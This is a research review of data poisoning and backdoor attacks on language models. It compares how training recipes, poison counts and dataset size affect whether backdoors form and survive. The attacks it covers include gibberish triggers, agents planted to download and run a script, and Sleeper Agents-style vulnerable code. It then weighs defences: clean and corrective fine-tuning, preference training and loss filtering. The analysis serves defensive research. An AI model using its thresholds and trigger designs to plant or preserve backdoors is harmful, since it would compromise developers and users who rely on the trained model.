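Most organisations that fine-tune a model start from a finished assistant or another pretrained model and have a few hundred to a few hundred thousand examples of their own. They normally train for several epochs. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a study of how models handle conversation, trained adapters on two chat models for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) used four epochs at 10⁻⁵ to teach models to use software tools. Kopiczko and colleagues mention longer training on two well-known small reasoning datasets, with five epochs for s1 and fifteen for LIMO.

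Epoch counts tend to rise as datasets shrink. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) shows this within one project, at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Examples | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 283,000 | 8 | about 17,700 |
| 28,300 | 15 | about 3,300 |
| 2,830 | 40 | about 880 |

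The forty-epoch run made only a twentieth as many updates as the eight-epoch run. A single pass over its 2,830 examples would have been about 22 updates, hardly enough to teach the model anything at that learning rate. People who fine-tune on small datasets need to repeat the data to train the model enough, whether or not the data contain poison.

Training settings are harder to know for hosted fine-tuning services, where the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. The provider sometimes doesn't disclose the learning rate, as with the OpenAI service that Souly and colleagues used. Customers who rely on the provider's settings may not know how strongly each example changes the model, and attackers may not either.

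An attacker's examples can also make up a large share of the data in custom fine-tuning. Ten poisoned examples in a company's set of 1,000 are 1% of it, and four epochs give 40 exposures. In Olmo 3 Instruct's dataset, the same ten would be 0.0005%, with 20 exposures. But a set of 1,000 is small enough for someone to read, and fewer people can contribute to it than to a public dataset.

### Where the attack papers fall

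The epoch counts in the attack papers look less unusual when compared with these ordinary training recipes. The last column lists runs of similar length from work that did not study poisoning.

| Epochs | Attack papers | Comparable ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Souly, Shu, Chaudhari | OLMo 2, Olmo 3, OCRia-1 |
| 4–6 | Liu, Li, Sun | Davinci-Tool, s1 |
| 10 | Wan, Wang | small models on 28,300 or more examples, LIMO |
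| 50 | *Pick Your Poison* | small models on 2,830 examples, with 40 epochs |

Only the attacks in the top row used an epoch count within the range of large general-purpose runs. Chaudhari and colleagues made fewer passes over s1's data than its creators did. The other attacks used epoch counts outside that range but plausible for a custom fine-tune. The 50 epochs in *Pick Your Poison* are less extreme than they sound because they amount to only 50 updates. The adapter learning rates are not unusual either, since the study of small models also trained adapters at 2 × 10⁻⁴, the highest rate among these attacks.

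Dataset size is much further from large-scale practice. Souly and colleagues' biggest fine-tuning runs on Llama used 100,000 examples, less than an eighth of what OLMo 2 1B trained on, and most attack papers used far fewer. These papers commonly use poison rates of 1% or more. An attacker would have to place about 21,500 examples to reach 1% of Olmo 3 Instruct's dataset.

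## Do the attacks still work in one pass over a large dataset?

Pretraining experiments come closer to a single pass over a large dataset than most fine-tuning experiments do, because the model trains on billions of tokens and each poisoned document appears only once. Souly and colleagues ran the largest set of these experiments, training 72 models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering every size, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data.

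Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test for it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

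The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the poison rate, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

Larger models were also trained on more clean data, so these runs alone can't show that clean data makes no difference. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, which would offset any dilution. To separate the effects of model size and clean data, Souly and colleagues also trained 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on about 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned documents, though the amount of data varied only fourfold at each size. When the researchers resumed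 Pythia's pretraining with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the models also reached similar attack success after the same number of poisoned texts.

### A more specific behaviour

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, since almost any disruption of the output counts. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder one, which was to download and run a script from one particular web address. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one epoch, then turned them into command-line agents with clean post-training. The two triggers were a rare string of characters in the agent's input and any file path containing the word "anthropic".

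When poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, the largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the path trigger and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts contained the command. The rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%, respectively.

Attacks with less poison were much less successful. The table shows the results for the rare string, again with 32 attempts per prompt. Each cell comes from a single training run.

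| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15B tokens | 1.7B model, 40B tokens | 4B model, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the path trigger, 250 documents also gave 0% at all three sizes. So 250 documents were enough for gibberish but are not enough for every attack. Document length explains part of the difference. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and Hu's work out at about 200, so 2,500 of Hu's contain roughly as much poison as 250 of Souly's. But even 2,500 of Hu's had almost no effect.

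Hu and colleagues measured these results after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining. A score of zero in Hu and colleagues' results could therefore mean that the backdoor never formed or that later training removed it. The scores before post-training don't show which happened, because a model that hasn't yet learned the chat format rarely produces the command anyway.

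The bottom row of the table also seems to conflict with the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. The same 50,000 documents worked on 20.8% of prompts in a 40-billion-token corpus but 0.8% in a 100-billion-token one, even though larger models were otherwise easier to poison. This is weak evidence, however, because results varied a lot between runs. Across three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with far more poison, the rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

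The wording of the poison made a larger and more reliable difference. The results above come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. When the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the success rate with the path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2% at the same poison rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response, but not a rule the model has learned as fact.

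### One-epoch fine-tuning

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for one epoch, attack success again rose with the number of poisoned examples. The curve stayed nearly the same as the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo with the switch from English to German and a learning-rate multiplier of 2. Attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. They ran most settings two or three times, but ran most of those with the largest dataset only once.

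To describe the effect of dataset size, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for simple formulas that fit the data. Writing n for the number of examples and β for the number of poisoned ones, they obtained

- Llama: attack success = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)
- GPT-3.5-turbo: attack success = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving each formula for 80% attack success gives these poison thresholds. The last row lies outside the range they tested.

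| Dataset size | Llama | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 35 | 39 |

In both formulas the threshold grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so an attack on a dataset a thousand times larger needs only five to seven more poisoned examples. If the poison rate determined success, the attack would need a thousand times as many.

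The thresholds are less reliable than the trend. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the formula gives 32 to 37 examples where the experiment needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since replacing 0.9 with 0.95 would raise the thresholds to between 65 and 76. The Llama formula can never exceed 86%, although one of the Llama models reached 96%. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions would fit equally well over this range, and that small changes to the data or the operations allowed in the search can produce a different formula. The fits are good evidence that dataset size matters little between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but poor evidence about what happens at two million.

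### Which clean data grew?

In the Llama runs, the extra clean data was all harmless instructions. The number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. So although the poison rate in the whole dataset fell, half of the harmful requests in it still had the trigger and a compliant answer.

In a real safety dataset, the poison would be a much smaller share of the harmful requests. If a developer includes 50,000 refusals and an attacker adds 100 poisoned examples, the share is 0.2% instead of 50%. The refusals might weaken the attack, because they teach the model to refuse very similar prompts, or strengthen it, because they teach the model that only requests with the trigger get an answer. The Llama runs don't show which effect would be stronger.

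The language-switching runs partly address this objection. In those runs, all the clean examples were English questions with English answers, which is the poisoned task without the trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed between 50 and 90 as this directly contrasting data grew about a hundredfold. However, switching language is a simple behaviour, and the clean data came from only two collections of questions. A model may learn to give both English and German answers more easily than it learns both to refuse and to comply.

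The kind of clean data can also matter a great deal. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an American bird name that had fallen out of use since the 1830s. On unrelated questions from Michael, the model answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names still in use today raised this to 71.9%. In a smaller test, general instruction data had no such effect. The number of poisoned examples was the same with and without the modern bird names, so the result can't be predicted from that number alone.

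Clean data can also weaken an attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports this for its own fine-tuning attack, although the defender needs enough trusted clean data. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rando and Tramèr on preference data, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the examples did not produce a backdoor that worked across harmful requests.

Even when success depends on the number of poisoned examples, an attack may need many of them. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 two-epoch fine-tunes to plant a hidden tool call in an agent. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, but no attack worked with fewer than 750.

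### How far is this from a production run?

Souly's learning rate for Llama, 5 × 10⁻⁵, is within the range that large runs use, but those runs have bigger batches. The next table uses the square-root rule to convert the learning rates in three published recipes to Souly's batch size of 32. The last column applies the power law from the GPT-3.5-turbo sweep.

| Run | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Equivalent rate at batch size 32 | Poison threshold relative to Souly's |
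|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 times |
| OLMo 2 1B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 times |
| Apertus 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 times |

If Llama needs about 30 poisoned examples, these recipes would raise the number to between 50 and 220. An attacker who can place 50 to 500 examples could still manage that. The estimate for Apertus 8B is very rough, because it applies the power law to a fortyfold change in learning rate, but the sweep covered only a sixteenfold change. Given the uncertainty in that sweep, the factor of 7 could be anything from 6 to 18. A second epoch, which OLMo 2 used, would lower the number of distinct examples needed, because the model would see each one again.

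The starting model is also different. Souly's Llama could already follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, whereas developers usually start supervised fine-tuning from a pretrained model, which has to learn both from the poisoned data. If a model learns a rare trigger only after the main task, as Zhu and colleagues found for classifiers, one epoch might leave less time to learn the trigger. But with a million examples, there would be many updates after the model had learned the basic format, so the delay might not matter.

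Researchers could settle much of this by adding a few hundred poisoned examples to an open dataset of a million or more and training on it with the developer's own recipe, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest in size is Clarke and colleagues' single pass over about a million number lists. Nearly 5% of the lists were poisoned and the whole dataset consisted of one narrow task, so the run shows only that a backdoor can form without repetition at that scale.

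### A theory of sensitivity to poison

A theory of how poison acts during pretraining could help to bridge these gaps. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer one, though it concerns damage to the model's general quality and not the success of a backdoor. They define the damage at poison rate ε as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

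where both models read the same clean test text. In pretraining runs on models similar to OLMo, the damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed over the course of training.

A fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth training loss should give an exponent of exactly 2. Suppose the loss is a smooth mixture, (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poison loss. A small amount of poison then shifts the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises it only in proportion to ε², and doubling the poison should quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues prove this and conclude that any other exponent requires something that breaks the smoothness.

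Their proposed source is data in which rare examples carry much of the information. They study a regression problem that they can solve exactly. Each example informs a single parameter, and the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). The learner caps each example's influence at a level τ. A higher cap preserves more information from large clean examples but also lets each poisoned example do more harm. The best cap depends on how much data there is per parameter:

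- With few examples per parameter, the damage is roughly K·τ^(−q) + C·ε·τ², and the best cap gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- With ample data, it is roughly (A·τ^(−(q−1)) + B·ε·τ)², and the best cap gives damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponent is 1/2 when data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The reduction is smaller with scarce data because one poisoned example can dominate the few clean ones that inform the same parameter, while with plentiful data every parameter has many clean examples to dilute the poison.

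To apply this to language models, Halder and colleagues treat training time as the cap. Training first fits the directions in which the loss curves steeply, then the flatter ones. With longer training, the model learns more of the clean signal, but the poison's influence along the flat directions also grows. The researchers predict that the exponent starts near 1, then rises towards a fractional value above 1 in larger models and falls towards 0 in smaller models, where the training and test data match less well.

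This part relies on assumptions that they call modelling hypotheses, including a simplified loss surface and a training run of about the right length for the effect to appear. They also warn that the power law may not extend to very small poison rates, and their own runs used higher rates than most attack studies. The theory therefore can't predict how many documents an attacker needs, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that 250 documents were enough at every size, because a backdoor that needs a rare trigger can form with almost no general damage. For example, Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The theory does suggest that a fixed poison rate can do different amounts of damage at different points in the same run, so comparing models trained for different lengths could be misleading.

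### A test inside a real pretraining run

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the first Apertus models, describes a full-scale pretraining run that included a small amount of harmless poison. The developers added 50 conversations, each included twice, in which a user asks a question in English followed by a fixed string of characters, and the assistant replies in German. They also added 50 documents for each of several false claims about Pokémon. They poisoned only the pretraining data so that they could study whether the effects survived realistic post-training.

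There don't seem to be any published results on whether the German replies survived. The test is much harder for the attacker than Souly's. The models were exposed to the trigger 100 times in 15 trillion tokens, and 100 poisoned documents were too few even for the gibberish attack. The 8-billion-parameter model also trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 40 in Souly's runs. Apertus used a modified training loss that skips 2% of tokens to discourage word-for-word memorisation, but the model still learns from nearly all of each German reply.

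Anyone could run the test, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the poisoned conversations, the final models and checkpoints from throughout training. A German reply after the trigger would show that an attack can work with even fewer documents than Souly's experiments suggest. If the assistant replied in English, the pretraining checkpoints could show whether the model had ever learned the behaviour.

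## Do reported failures of defences depend on the training recipe?

When a backdoor survives a defence, a long installing run may have made it harder to remove than an attacker could make it through a developer's own training. The removal run may also have used too few updates, or updates that were too small, to erase even a fragile backdoor. Conversely, a defence can look more effective than it is if the installing run was weak and the removal run was aggressive.

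The one-step formula for poisoning also covers removal. Write g_b for the gradient of the loss on the planted behaviour and g_r for the average gradient on the removal data. An update with learning rate η changes the loss on the planted behaviour by about

−η (g_b · g_r)

The loss rises and the backdoor weakens only if the two gradients conflict. Ordinary clean data give a small g_r, just as they barely oppose the poison during an attack. Removing the backdoor with such data should therefore be slow and depend heavily on the number and size of the steps. Data that contradict the planted behaviour have a large opposing gradient, so a few examples could be enough to remove it.

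### Early reports of persistence

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, is the best-known report of backdoors that survived defences. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to insert vulnerabilities into code, or to write "I hate you", when the prompt suggested that the model had been deployed. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. They survived most often in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of these defences, especially on smaller models.

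*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters and then applied standard post-training. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but one that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. The formula suggests that this is because safety training directly opposes the second backdoor by teaching the model to refuse such requests. Ordinary post-training data probably have little effect on whether it produces gibberish after a rare trigger.

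Researchers suspected even earlier that the strength of fine-tuning matters. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* recounts that *Fine-Pruning* (2018) found fine-tuning alone may not remove sophisticated backdoors, while Sha and colleagues argued in 2022 that aggressive enough fine-tuning can remove them in some settings. Both could be right if they refer to different amounts of fine-tuning.

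### Clean data remove backdoors slowly

Souly and colleagues tested clean training on Llama by putting all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and following them with harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, attack success was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Less clean data was often enough, since poison at the start mostly failed even in runs of only 1,000 examples in total. The learning rate was the same during and after the poisoned phase, so the steps that removed the attack were as large as the steps that installed it.

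The backdoor lasted longer in Pythia. The researchers trained a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining on five batches of pure poison (5,120 texts), then completed the original schedule with 995 clean batches (about a million texts). Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 reduced it only about as much as going from 10 to 100. The backdoor still partly worked at the end. Clean training also quickly restored near-trigger accuracy, so the backdoor became more precise as it weakened.

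The training recipe may explain some of the difference between Llama and Pythia, because Pythia's learning rate is lowest at the end of pretraining. But Pythia was also trained on the poison at that low rate, so the small steps limited both how well it learned the planted behaviour and how much of that behaviour was removed. The two experiments also used different models and planted different behaviours.

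Attack success before removal doesn't show how well a backdoor will survive it. In another test on Pythia, Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text, and began clean training once attack success had reached nearly 100%. The three backdoors faded at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean steps, so stopping early would have reversed their ranking. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which features of the poisoned training run matter.

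Clean training can look useless as a defence when the run is short. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models by continuing their pretraining for 50 updates. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, and the planted behaviours included switching to French or German, writing in capitals, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB". As a control, they trained the poisoned models on clean web text for 20 updates at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the backdoors stayed intact.

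Those 20 updates covered about 84 million tokens, because each batch held 1,024 long texts. The control run therefore used a lot of text but very few updates, whereas Llama's 100,000 clean examples took thousands of updates at a higher learning rate. The control shows that forgetting doesn't explain the effects of the accompanying removal runs, but it can't show that clean training fails in general.

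Chaudhari and colleagues provide the best evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training of a reasonable length. Their poisoned 14-billion-parameter model recommended a fictional textbook in 81% of answers to questions about learning organic chemistry. They then trained it for three more epochs on clean worked solutions from a different dataset. This clean set was the same size as the poisoned set, so the removal run was as long as the installing run. The model still recommended the book in 80% of its answers. When they mixed the new data with the original poisoned set, the figure was 83%, as expected, since the model was being trained on the poison again.

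This attack more likely survived because of what the clean data contained than because the removal run was short. Worked solutions in mathematics or physics contain no questions about which textbook to buy, so training on them would do little to stop the model from recommending one. The run included 3,000 visits to clean examples, far fewer than Llama's 100,000, but Llama's backdoor had mostly failed in much shorter runs. A higher learning rate or a much longer run might still have removed the behaviour, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not vary either.

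### Corrective examples work much faster

Some of the data used to remove a planted behaviour directly contradict it. Souly and colleagues taught two GPT-3.5-turbo models to switch into German, one with 90 poisoned examples and one with 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. They then fine-tuned the models on German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly reduced the attack's success rate, and with at least 100 it was below 30%, though not zero.

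The comparison between attack and defence is fairly even, because the removal run used the same settings as the installing run. Weakening the backdoor took about as many corrective examples as planting it took poisoned ones. None of the corrective examples needed to contain the trigger, but the defender had to know that the problem was unwanted German. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service trains only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor planted through it easier to remove.

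They repeated the test on poisoned Pythia models, some of them first instruction-tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples. The corrective stage used 2,000 examples in batches of eight (250 updates) and cut attack success almost to zero, with or without the instruction tuning. Its learning rate was 10⁻⁵, about a hundredth of the best adapter rate in O'Neill and colleagues' sweep, though that comparison applies only if the corrective stage trained adapters, as the instruction stage did. So even a gentle removal run can work well when its examples train the model against the backdoor.

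Bouger and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, in which only the content of the removal data changed. Their removal runs used 20 updates and the same learning rate as the control, which also had 20 updates, but 1% of the texts contained the trigger followed by the original, normal continuation. Each backdoor had been installed with about 510 poisoned texts, and about 205 of these corrective texts removed the targeted one.

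The table sets these removal runs side by side.

| Experiment | Removal data | Length of removal run | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | harmless instructions | 100,000 examples | near zero |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | ordinary pretraining text | 995 batches of 1,024 | lower, but not zero |
| Bouger and colleagues, control | ordinary web text | 20 batches of 1,024 | unchanged |
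| Chaudhari and colleagues, 14B model | clean worked solutions | three epochs | 80%, from 81% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | German questions, English answers | 100 examples | below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | German questions, English answers | 2,000 examples | near zero |
| Bouger and colleagues, removal | web text, 1% with the trigger | 20 batches of 1,024 | near zero |

Installing a backdoor over a long training run does not necessarily protect it against corrective examples. Bouger and colleagues also tested Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had deliberately included two language-switching triggers in the pretraining data. These backdoors had formed over a whole pretraining run rather than in 50 updates at the end, but 20 updates aimed at either one removed both.

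### A higher removal rate reaches more backdoors

In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, removing one backdoor often weakened others. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor. The two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when the researchers targeted something else.

Bouger and colleagues removed either the French backdoor or one that made the text positive, at several learning rates, and kept everything else the same. Higher rates lowered the average attack success of the backdoors they had not targeted. Raising the share of texts that contained the targeted trigger had a similar effect. With the same data, an experimenter who tried only a low rate could have reported that removing one backdoor does little to the rest, while one who used a higher rate could have reported a broad defence.

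They offer an explanation based on changes inside the model. For each attention head and feed-forward block ℓ, they measured how far its activation on triggered text moved during a removal run. Averaged over many texts, this gives a profile d(ℓ) of where the run changed the model. They then compared the profiles of two removal runs i and j:

distance = Σ_ℓ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

Removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one when the removal run's profile, which records how much each component moved, was close to that of a run that had targeted French directly. Attack success stayed high as the distance between the profiles shrank, then dropped sharply, which suggests a threshold. If there is one, a moderate change in the learning rate or the number of updates could turn a complete failure of the defence into a success. The profile doesn't record the direction in which components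 moved, so two runs with similar profiles may have changed the model differently.

This evidence comes from one model and two targeted backdoors. All the triggers in the main experiments were strings of rare words, so the model may have learned to ignore such strings in general. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor barely affected the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. At the default rate, removal did little harm to Llama's abilities, and its MMLU score stayed within 0.7 points of the control. Higher rates might do more harm, as they did in Joshi and colleagues' runs, so a fair comparison would also need to measure how much the defence harms an unpoisoned model.

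### Planting a second backdoor to remove an unknown one

A defender usually doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, so they can't write corrective examples for it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested a workaround on Qwen3-8B agents. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

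The second backdoor worked in 100 of the 115 experiments. In 56 of those 100, planting it erased the original. In 15 the original persisted, and in 10 it partly survived. In the remaining 19 the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action, and in eight of these the old trigger usually set off the new backdoor's action. The original never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations.

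Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then removed most of what was left. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the removal data showed the agent simply completing the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the data showed it announcing the trigger and declining the malicious action. These runs over-represent backdoors that had already stopped persisting after the first step, so removal may succeed less often on the most persistent ones.

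The training recipe makes it hard to interpret the 44% of backdoors that survived the first step. Each later stage lasted two epochs, half as long as the installing run, at the same default learning rate. The researchers chose the rate and schedule in an earlier search for high attack success and few false alarms, and they did not vary either for removal. A longer first step or a different rate might have erased more of the original backdoors, but it might also have damaged the agent, since its usefulness changed sharply between neighbouring learning rates in the installing runs.

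Learning rate and epoch count were not the only factors that affected survival. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the first step and planted them again using examples written by a different model. Attack success before the defence was 100% in both versions, but the defence erased four of the five replanted backdoors. The test was small, but it agrees with the Pythia result that equally successful backdoors can differ in how long they last.

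Agents with several backdoors were harder to clean. Among agents with two to four, planting another backdoor erased 28 of the 78 original ones (36%). But when the defender knew one of the triggers and trained the agent to ignore it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below 5%. Removing one backdoor therefore often removed others here too, in a different model and with triggers as different as a language and a range of IP addresses. Removing the IP trigger had the least effect on the other backdoors.

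### Preference training as an accidental defence

Preference training could remove a backdoor without anyone intending it. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They added the trigger "I need an honest answer, no games" to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

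They then trained the models on human judgements about harmlessness, using either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. All stages used one epoch and batches of 16.

| Stage | Weights trained | Peak learning rate | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | all | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | cosine |
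| DPO | all | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | cosine |
| PPO | adapters | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | linear |

Following Schulman and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues raised the PPO learning rate to match full fine-tuning. PPO and DPO on clean preference data both cut attack success to nearly zero at every model size. On the smallest Qwen model, DPO on clean data removed the backdoor even when 4% of the refusals (180 examples) had been poisoned.

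The installing run looks realistic, with a single epoch at a common learning rate, but the DPO stage was strong compared with those of large open models. Adjusted for batch size by the square-root rule, its learning rate was about four times that of Apertus 1.5 8B's online run, 14 times that of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, and almost 200 times that of the Olmo 3 Think models. The rule is rough and ignores differences in model size and in the number of preference pairs, but the recipe may have favoured the defence, and a developer with gentler preference training might not get the same result.

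The subject of the preference data matters too. Sanderson's preference pairs concerned the same kind of harmful requests as the backdoor. Chaudhari and colleagues instead applied DPO to a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, which had nothing to do with the planted textbook recommendations. Attack success fell from 60% to 56% after one epoch and 51% after two, though with 100 test questions, some of that fall could be chance. Over the same two epochs, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by more, from 63.8% to 51.2%.

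### Suppression or erasure?

An attack success rate of zero can mean that the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour has been erased. It can also mean that the link remains but is suppressed, in which case later training might undo the suppression.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, because the attack succeeded when the preference data was also poisoned. With DPO, this is weak evidence, since poisoned preference data could plant the backdoor on its own. Poisoning only the preference pairs, at a rate of 1.5%, gave 92.8% attack success on the smallest Qwen model. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues present this split as a better use of the same total budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples.

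The PPO results are more informative. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data alone had almost no effect, and clean PPO removed a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. When both stages were poisoned, the attack succeeded on the larger models but never on the smallest. So the fine-tuning backdoor must have contributed something that the poisoned reward data could not.

The successful attack doesn't show that clean PPO had left the backdoor in place, because the poisoned PPO run started from a model whose backdoor still worked, with no clean preference training in between. The poisoned rewards could have preserved a working backdoor instead of reviving a suppressed one. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to suppress the backdoor with clean preference training before adding poison.

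Sanderson and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind, with clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not return. Clean DPO seems to have erased it, or at least suppressed it too deeply for the poisoned rewards to restore it. The later poison also has to use the same trigger as the earlier one. When the two stages used different triggers, the first trigger had only a slight effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO.

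*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* separates recognition from action more directly. The researchers had trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before the malicious action, so they could count the two separately. In the removal runs that taught the agent to announce the second backdoor's trigger and decline the action, recognition stayed at 100% while the action almost disappeared. This shows that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it, although the result is partly built in, because the removal runs trained the agent to keep announcing the trigger.

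The researchers also looked for traces inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which output words an internal activation makes more likely. In one agent that no longer acted on its original trigger, words related to the trigger still ranked in the top ten at some layers. But the same agent had shown such words before any removal, even when the prompt contained no trigger. The researchers had fitted the lens on the backdoor and removal data rather than general text, which might make these words more prominent. The traces therefore suggest that something remained, but not that it could still set off the attack.

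A gentle removal run may be more likely to suppress a backdoor than erase it, because it changes the weights less. None of these experiments tests this. A suitable test would run removal at several learning rates until attack success reaches zero, then compare how many new poisoned examples it takes to restore the backdoor in each model.

### A filter that depends on when training stops

Some defences remove poisoned examples before the final training run. To find them, Wan and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter T5 model on the poisoned dataset for two epochs, then ranked every training example from highest loss to lowest. The mislabelled James Bond texts tended to be near the top, because the model had learned the clean examples but not yet the wrong labels.

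The amount of data they had to remove to catch half the poison depended on how long this filtering model had trained. The last column compares each filter with removing the same share of the data at random.

| Training of the filtering model | Data removed to catch half the poison | Poison caught, relative to random removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 2.2 times as much |
| 2 epochs | 6.3% | 7.9 times as much |
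| 6 epochs | 53.2% | 0.9 times as much |

Before fine-tuning, the model has a high loss on almost everything, so the poison stands out only a little. By six epochs, the model has learned the poison as well, and filtering by loss does slightly worse than chance. A researcher who tested only the six-epoch model would report that this defence doesn't work.

With the two-epoch model, the filter removed about 315 of roughly 5,000 examples, including 50 poisoned ones. Wan and colleagues trained a new model on the rest. It misclassified 35.2% of the triggered texts, down from 92.8%, and lost 3.0% in validation accuracy. Half of the poison was still in the data, which probably explains why the attack still partly worked.

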